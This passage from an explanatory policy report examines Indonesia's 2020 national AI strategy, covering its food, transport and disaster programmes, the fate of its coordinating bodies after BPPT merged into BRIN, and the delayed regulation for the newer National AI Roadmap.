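One of the charts behind this argument is labelled as the proportion of spending that goes on food, but it shows amounts in rupiah, from about Rp 436,000 a month in West Sulawesi to Rp 979,000 in Jakarta. Poor households usually spend less money on food than rich ones, but a larger share of their income. A high figure in this chart may therefore be a sign of wealth, and software that treated it as a sign of hardship would send help to the wrong places.

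BPPT's other method uses satellite images taken at night, on the reasoning that bright areas are usually richer than dark ones. The images can show which places lack electricity. But by 2020 about 99% of Indonesian households officially had electricity, so light alone could no longer distinguish most poor areas from rich ones. Brightness still varies with income, but interpreting it requires surveys on the ground.

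The scheduled programmes would map farmland, help small farmers without collateral get bank loans, locate disadvantaged areas, predict crop failures and forecast food stocks. The research chapter adds sensors and drones to check soil and crops, robots for planting and spraying, chatbots for advice, and predictions of fish catches. Large robots suit few Indonesian farms, because around six in ten farming households that use land have less than half a hectare. The food-security timetable does not include fisheries, although the research chapter's goal of making Indonesia's food industry a regional powerhouse depends on both farming and fishing.

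The best-known attempt at smart fish farming came from a private company, eFishery, which was founded in 2013 and sold automatic feeders for fish ponds. It became one of Indonesia's most valuable start-ups and told investors that it had more than 400,000 feeders in use. An investigation for its board, reported in January 2025, found only about 24,000 and concluded that managers had greatly inflated the company's revenue. Companies' figures for their own AI projects need checking before they count as evidence of progress in the sector.

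### A worked example: predicting the rice harvest

The timetable divides crop-failure prediction into three programmes. The first collects data from the weather agency and the agriculture and industry ministries, the second prepares the infrastructure, and the third applies data analysis and AI. The agriculture ministry takes part in all three. Under a related quick win, the ministry and LAPAN, the space agency, were to forecast rice harvests from satellite images.

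The government already had good data on rice harvests. BPPT and the statistics agency BPS had developed a survey that BPS has used for official rice figures since 2018. Every month, surveyors visit a sample of 300-metre squares and record the rice's growth stage at nine points in each. Rice takes three to four months to grow, so the share of fields at each stage gives an estimate of the harvest for the next three months.

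Satellites can cover the fields between the sampled squares. Clouds limit the use of ordinary cameras in the wet season, but radar passes through them. A newly flooded paddy reflects little radar back to the satellite, and the reflection grows stronger as the plants rise above the water. The agriculture ministry's SISCrop system uses radar images from the European Sentinel-1 satellites to map these stages of rice growth across the country.

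LAPAN became part of BRIN in 2021, and many of the agriculture ministry's researchers later moved there. The ministry kept SISCrop. BPS also kept its field survey, and in late 2025 it used the survey, not an AI forecast, to estimate that year's rice production at about 34.8 million tonnes, roughly four million more than in 2024.

Indonesia can forecast its harvest a few months ahead, using a method older than the strategy, and can monitor rice growth by satellite through a ministry project. Predicting crop failure is harder. Production fell from 31.5 million tonnes in 2022 to 31.1 million in 2023 and 30.6 million in 2024, after a drought linked to El Niño. A useful system would have warned particular districts early enough for them to change their planting dates or find water. Neither the strategy's timetable nor its quick win requires anyone to compare predictions with the fields that failed,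 which is the only way to know whether the warnings are worth acting on.

The National AI Roadmap builds on the strategy, according to GovInsider's *Indonesia unveils national AI roadmap*. Its white paper has ten priority sectors and still covers food, with plans to use AI in the free-meal programme.

### Mobility and smart cities

Indonesia's cities are growing, and BPPT estimates that congestion in several large ones costs Rp 56 trillion a year. It puts logistics costs at 24% of GDP, compared with 14% in Thailand. In 2023 the government published a much lower figure of 14.29% for 2022, but it had changed the method, so the difference doesn't measure what technology has achieved.

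BPPT's smart city would use cameras and sensors to measure traffic, and AI to adjust the lights to the queues. Road tolls and parking charges would change with demand, bins would signal when they were full, and satellite images would show where buildings had replaced green space. For public transport, the research chapter proposes predicting passenger demand, planning timetables and finding faults before vehicles break down. Self-driving buses would come after 2025. The ten programmes in the sector's own timetable mostly prepare for this by digitising services and connecting city data.

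Jakarta has gone furthest with AI-based traffic lights, and by 2025 had them at 65 of its 321 junctions with signals. Traffic police began using cameras to issue fines there in 2018, and in March 2021 they extended the system to 12 regional forces, with 244 cameras. Both systems fit BPPT's list, but city transport officials and the police developed them for their own purposes.

The strategy's first chapter calls for the planned capital to be green, smart and modern, and recommends using AI there as fully as possible in every sector, but none of the ten programmes mentions the capital. The new city, Nusantara in East Kalimantan, tested a Chinese-made driverless tram in 2024. The capital's authority found that the tram could not run reliably without a driver and decided to send it back. Nusantara is now due to become the political capital in 2028.

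This sector also includes disasters. For forest fires, BPPT proposes combining weather data with images from towers and satellites to detect fires sooner. Its reasoning is that natural fires, mostly from lightning, burn a larger area than fires people start. That claim seems to come from another country, because in Indonesia people cause nearly all forest and peat fires, often to clear land. Faster detection still helps firefighters, but it does not remove the incentive to burn.

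The tsunami quick win has a sounder basis. Geophysicists would label past recordings from seismic and sea-level sensors, and a model would learn which patterns came before a tsunami. BPPT suggests combining this model with physics-based ones, which is sensible because large tsunamis are too rare to provide many examples. Sea-level data matter because not every tsunami follows a strong earthquake. In December 2018, part of the volcano Anak Krakatau collapsed into the sea, and the waves killed more than 400 people without warning from the national system. BPPT ran buoys that could detect such waves offshore, but the programme lapsed after the agency joined BRIN. The warning system now depends mainly on earthquake data and coastal tide gauges.

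## Who was to carry it out, and how does the newer AI roadmap relate to it?

BPPT, on which the tsunami buoys depended, was also supposed to carry out all of the strategy's research programmes. It was less clear who would direct the whole effort. According to Rizal, in March 2020 Hammam still counted governance, including leadership, command and direction, among the strategy's four main components. By July, research and industrial innovation had replaced it. BPPT dealt with the organisation that would run the strategy in the last four pages of the text.

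### A coordinator outside the bureaucracy

BPPT proposed a coordinator called KORI-KA, short for Collaboration for AI Research and Industrial Innovation, which would bring together government, industry, universities and communities. As a steering body, it would choose priority projects, pick a centre of excellence for each industry, coordinate supporting policies and supervise progress. It would also serve as a programme office, planning the work, handling budgets and financing, keeping projects in line with one another and evaluating the results.

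If the government wanted software to read chest X-rays, for example, it would set the challenge and the target. Hospitals and companies would define the task, supply the data and provide some of the money, and university researchers would apply their work to it. KORI-KA would choose who led the project and check that it stayed on track. The research ministry was to set up KORI-KA with the industry and education ministries, BPPT and LIPI. BPPT considered KORI-KA so essential that it called for it to be a quick win, but left it off the list of 11 quick wins.

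The last chapter describes a similar organisation with a much bigger task, carrying out the whole strategy until 2045. BPPT does not make clear whether this is KORI-KA itself or a larger body that would include it. The organisation would be light and independent of the bureaucracy, with open recruitment and private-sector pay. It would run most of its programmes without government money. It would have a fixed first term, for example three years, and would continue only if it met success criteria set at the start.

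The fixed term is a sensible safeguard against KORI-KA outliving its usefulness, although BPPT did not propose any criteria. The funding is a bigger problem. KORI-KA would have to supervise ministries' projects without controlling any of their money, and ministries usually listen to whoever controls their money. It was also supposed to be free of private and political interests, yet companies were the most likely source of its income.

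BPPT also proposed an AI Council, an independent committee of experts from industry, government and universities. The council would settle disputes over data, look out for new technologies and advise an "Office for AI", which BPPT describes only as an office for managing AI nationally. The idea may have come from Singapore, whose National AI Office and advisory council appear in the strategy's first chapter, but Singapore's office was part of the government. BPPT does not explain how an Indonesian office would share the work with KORI-KA, although the two would have overlapped a good deal.

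### From BPPT to BRIN

The institutions meant to set all this up did not last long. Law 11/2019 on science and technology had called for a national agency to integrate research, and officials disagreed over whether it should coordinate the existing agencies or absorb them. President Joko Widodo decided that it should absorb them. In April 2021 he merged the research ministry into the education ministry and made BRIN a separate agency. Presidential regulations 33/2021 and 78/2021 brought BPPT, LIPI, the space agency and the nuclear agency into BRIN, and the merger took effect in September.

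BRIN took over BPPT's staff, laboratories and research tasks. Its new head, Laksana Tri Handoko, had led LIPI and sat on the panel that reviewed the strategy. MFAT found in 2023 that BRIN still referred to the strategy in its planning and worked on AI in the same five priority sectors.

In 2022 BRIN set up a research centre for AI and cybersecurity, whose tasks included drafting AI regulations. Its research themes were computer vision, machine learning and cybersecurity. The centre can advise on technical rules, but it has no authority over how the health or agriculture ministry spends its budget. BPPT had also lacked that authority, but it had convened the ministries to draft the strategy and was named in much of the timetable. Even the timetable for 2025–2045 lists BPPT as the implementer of the research programmes, so nobody could follow it as written after 2021.

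The merger left no government office clearly in charge of the whole strategy. BPPT had given the leading role to the research ministry, but by late 2023 the communications ministry was deciding what to do with the text.

### KORIKA in practice

KORI-KA was set up under the name KORIKA, without the hyphen. Hammam, whose post as head of BPPT disappeared in the merger, became its president. KORIKA is not a state agency, and no law or presidential regulation gives it power over ministries or public money. BPPT had called the government's role in legitimizing the coordinator "crucial", and KORIKA most obviously lacks this part of the design. It can bring people together and give advice, but it cannot make a ministry start a project or stop one that is going badly.

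Its recorded work is consistent with those limits. In July 2023 it was on the team drafting the presidential regulation. That November it joined BRIN, AI Singapore and two companies, GLAIR and Datasaur, in an agreement to develop an Indonesian language model. It also took part in the BRICS+ AI Alliance, a Russian-led network of national AI associations that President Vladimir Putin announced in December 2024, a month before Indonesia joined BRICS.

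KORIKA and Datasaur launched a chatbot called KORIKA Chat at the AI Innovation Summit in September 2025. According to VOI's *Korika Launches Korika Chat, Local GenAI Plantform For Access To Public Information* (2025), it searches public information and an organisation's own documents, including PDFs and spreadsheets. It uses open-source technology, and customers can run it on their own servers, which gives them control over their data. Hammam called it a "manifestation of Indonesia's digital sovereignty", though Datasaur is a California start-up with staff in Indonesia.

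The chatbot is also hard to reconcile with KORIKA's intended role as coordinator, for which BPPT had listed fair competition as a principle. Its target customers are state-owned companies, public institutions and small businesses, whom other Indonesian AI companies also want to serve. A coordinator that launches a product with one company has a stake in that company's success, which makes it harder for the others to accept its advice on whom the government should support.

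### An unfinished revision

KORIKA's most important task for the strategy was to revise it. The communications ministry asked for the revision because of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than two years after the strategy's launch. VOI's *CORIKA Targets Revision Of Artificial Intelligence Stranas Can Be Completed Before Election* reported on 30 November 2023 that Hammam wanted to finish before the general election, 11 weeks away. He worried that further delay would leave the strategy behind the next generation of models.

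Nezar Patria, a deputy communications minister, said the strategy would become a presidential regulation and that its text did not cover the previous two years of development. He wanted the update to deal with bias, discrimination and "hallucinations", the false statements that language models present as fact. These were good reasons to revise the ethics chapter in particular. But Patria also said the regulation would cover 2020–2024, so even if the president had signed it on election day, it would have been in force for less than 11 months.

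No revised strategy took effect before the election or in the rest of 2024. Prabowo Subianto won the presidency and took office that October, and the communications ministry became the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi). Komdigi then wrote a new plan, the National AI Roadmap, while the 2020 strategy remained unchanged.

### What the missing regulation meant

Officials missed one date after another for the presidential regulation on the strategy, and the government never issued it.

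Presidential regulations rank below laws and government regulations, but they bind ministries. They also affect budgets, because a ministry bases its annual budget on its own five-year plan, which must follow the national five-year plan, itself a presidential regulation. A ministry could therefore pay for one of the strategy's programmes if the programme was already in its plans, as electronic health records were. Otherwise, the ministry had no duty to add the programme, and neither KORIKA nor BRIN could use the strategy to make it do so.

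Many of the AI projects now under way in public services grew out of a regulation on electronic government. One Data Indonesia also had a regulation, but agencies still kept conflicting records. A regulation on Stranas KA would have given officials a reason to start its programmes, but many of those programmes also needed data, staff and agreement between ministries, which a regulation would not have supplied.

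### The National AI Roadmap

Komdigi published the roadmap as a draft white paper in August 2025, together with draft guidelines on AI ethics. It asked for comments on both, according to *Konsultasi Publik Buku Putih Peta Jalan Kecerdasan Artifisial Nasional* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database. BPPT had also promised to ask for comments on the strategy.

Another OECD entry, *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026), supplied by Indonesia's national contact point, describes the roadmap as putting the strategy into operation and setting priorities for 2025–2029. The roadmap's seven elements include all four of the strategy's focus areas, and also investment. The strategy does not discuss costs, a gap the white paper partly fills by proposing a sovereign AI fund for 2027–2029.

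The newer roadmap doubles the number of priority sectors from five to ten. It keeps health, education, food, bureaucratic reform and transport, and adds fields such as finance, energy and housing. A list that covers most of the economy gives ministries little help in deciding what to do first.

In practice, the president's own programmes may settle that. In June, Widianto (2026), in *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs*, reported on a draft presidential regulation that would have ministries and regional governments adopt AI from 2026 to 2029, especially in those programmes. One of them provides free meals to schoolchildren and others and is worth about $15 billion, according to Digital Watch's *Indonesia plans AI integration across major government programmes*. Unlike most of the strategy's projects, it already has a large budget and the president's attention.

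AI could plausibly help plan menus and deliveries on this scale. Food safety has been a more serious problem, since thousands of children fell ill after eating the meals in 2025. Software might spot patterns in reports of illness, but preventing illness depends mostly on clean kitchens and enough inspectors. If officials choose AI projects because the projects belong to a priority programme, they may overlook more useful ones.

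The draft also sets a new economic target: the government wants AI to raise GDP by 12%, according to *Pemerintah Bakal Integrasikan AI ke Program Utama, Termasuk Program MBG* (Perwitasari, 2026). The figure may well come from a 2020 report by the consultancy Kearney, which forecast an effect of that size by 2030. If so, it refers to the size of the whole economy. It is unclear whether the strategy's own GDP targets do too.

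### A regulation still waiting for a signature

The roadmap's regulation has also been late. In October 2025 the government postponed its AI rules until 2026, according to *AI rules pushed to 2026 as govt charts next move* (Juwita, 2025). Ministries and agencies would have to write their own AI guidelines once the roadmap was out, and detailed enforcement would come under each sector's rules. Banks and hospitals do need different rules, but someone has to notice when two ministries' guidelines conflict. Edwin Hidayat Abdullah, a director general at Komdigi, said the roadmap itself would align rules across sectors, according to parliament's research note *Urgensi Pengaturan Peta Jalan Artificial Intelligence di Indonesia* (2026).

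Komdigi announced on 27 July 2026 that drafting was complete on the regulation, which covers both the roadmap and AI ethics, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced completion of drafting* (2026). Patria said the next day that the draft had passed review by the ministries and needed only the president's approval, according to a summary in MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026). At the end of October, Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026) still described the government as formulating the roadmap. The regulation had no number or signing date at that point.

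Some critics think a presidential regulation is the wrong instrument, or at least not enough. The Jakarta Post's September editorial, *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026), called it "fundamentally insufficient" to rely only on executive orders and decrees for such a consequential technology. Indonesian law supports this objection. Only laws and regional regulations can create criminal penalties, so a presidential regulation cannot make a harmful use of AI a crime. A president can also change or revoke such a regulation without parliament's approval, so it offers people only weak protection from the government's own use of AI.

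The government argues for caution and flexibility. In June, Komdigi said its rules were meant to encourage productive use of AI, according to Antara News' *AI regulation aims to boost productive use of technology* (2026). In October, Patria warned that AI agents authorized to act for a bank could cause heavy losses, and that a wrong diagnosis could cost lives. Even so, he wanted to map the technology before regulating it so that the rules would not be "overly burdensome". He said Indonesia could rely on existing laws on electronic transactions and personal data until then. Those laws help when an AI system misuses someone's records, but they are less useful when it handles the data properly and still gives a patient the wrong diagnosis.

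The two sides disagree mostly about the order. Patria plans a dedicated AI law after the regulation, and in November parliament's Commission I, which oversees communications, proposed an AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme, as CNN Indonesia's *Komisi I Usul RUU AI Masuk Prolegnas di DPR* (2026) reported. Starting with a regulation makes sense if the president signs it quickly, because ministries can learn from it before parliament fixes the rules in law. The case for delaying the law weakens the longer he takes to sign.

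### Twenty-five years or four

Patria also argued in September 2026 that if the government set AI policy for ten years, it might not be able to change regulations fast enough. His example was generative AI, whose power and side effects had surprised even its developers. The roadmap therefore covers a medium-term period, as Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026) reported. By that standard, the 25-year period of Stranas KA is far too long.

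Stranas KA offers some support for his view. Its second timetable covers 20 years in one table, with columns five years apart, and nobody could have known in 2020 which products would make sense in 2035. The plan for chatbots that answer from a prepared list of questions was already dated by 2023. But other parts have aged well. Indonesia still needs better data, more specialists and more computing power, and none of these can be built within a single presidential term. The strategy needed a short timetable for its lists of products and a long one for the supercomputer centre and the training of teachers.

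Patria also kept long-term goals, tying the roadmap to Golden Indonesia and a digital vision for 2045. His position is compatible with the official account if the strategy sets the direction and the roadmap provides the programmes, but not if ministries should still follow the strategy's own programmes for 2025–2045.

Besides the pace of technology, the national planning cycle and the presidential term probably influenced the roadmap's length. Indonesia's national development plan runs from 2025 to 2029, and Prabowo's term ends in October 2029. A roadmap that matches both is easier to fund, but the next president may feel free to drop it, as Prabowo's government was free to set aside the strategy's programmes.

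Delay also does more harm to a short plan. Patria called the roadmap a five-year plan, but the period he gave, 2026–2029, covers only four years. If Prabowo signed the regulation at the start of 2027, ministries would have three years left to carry it out.
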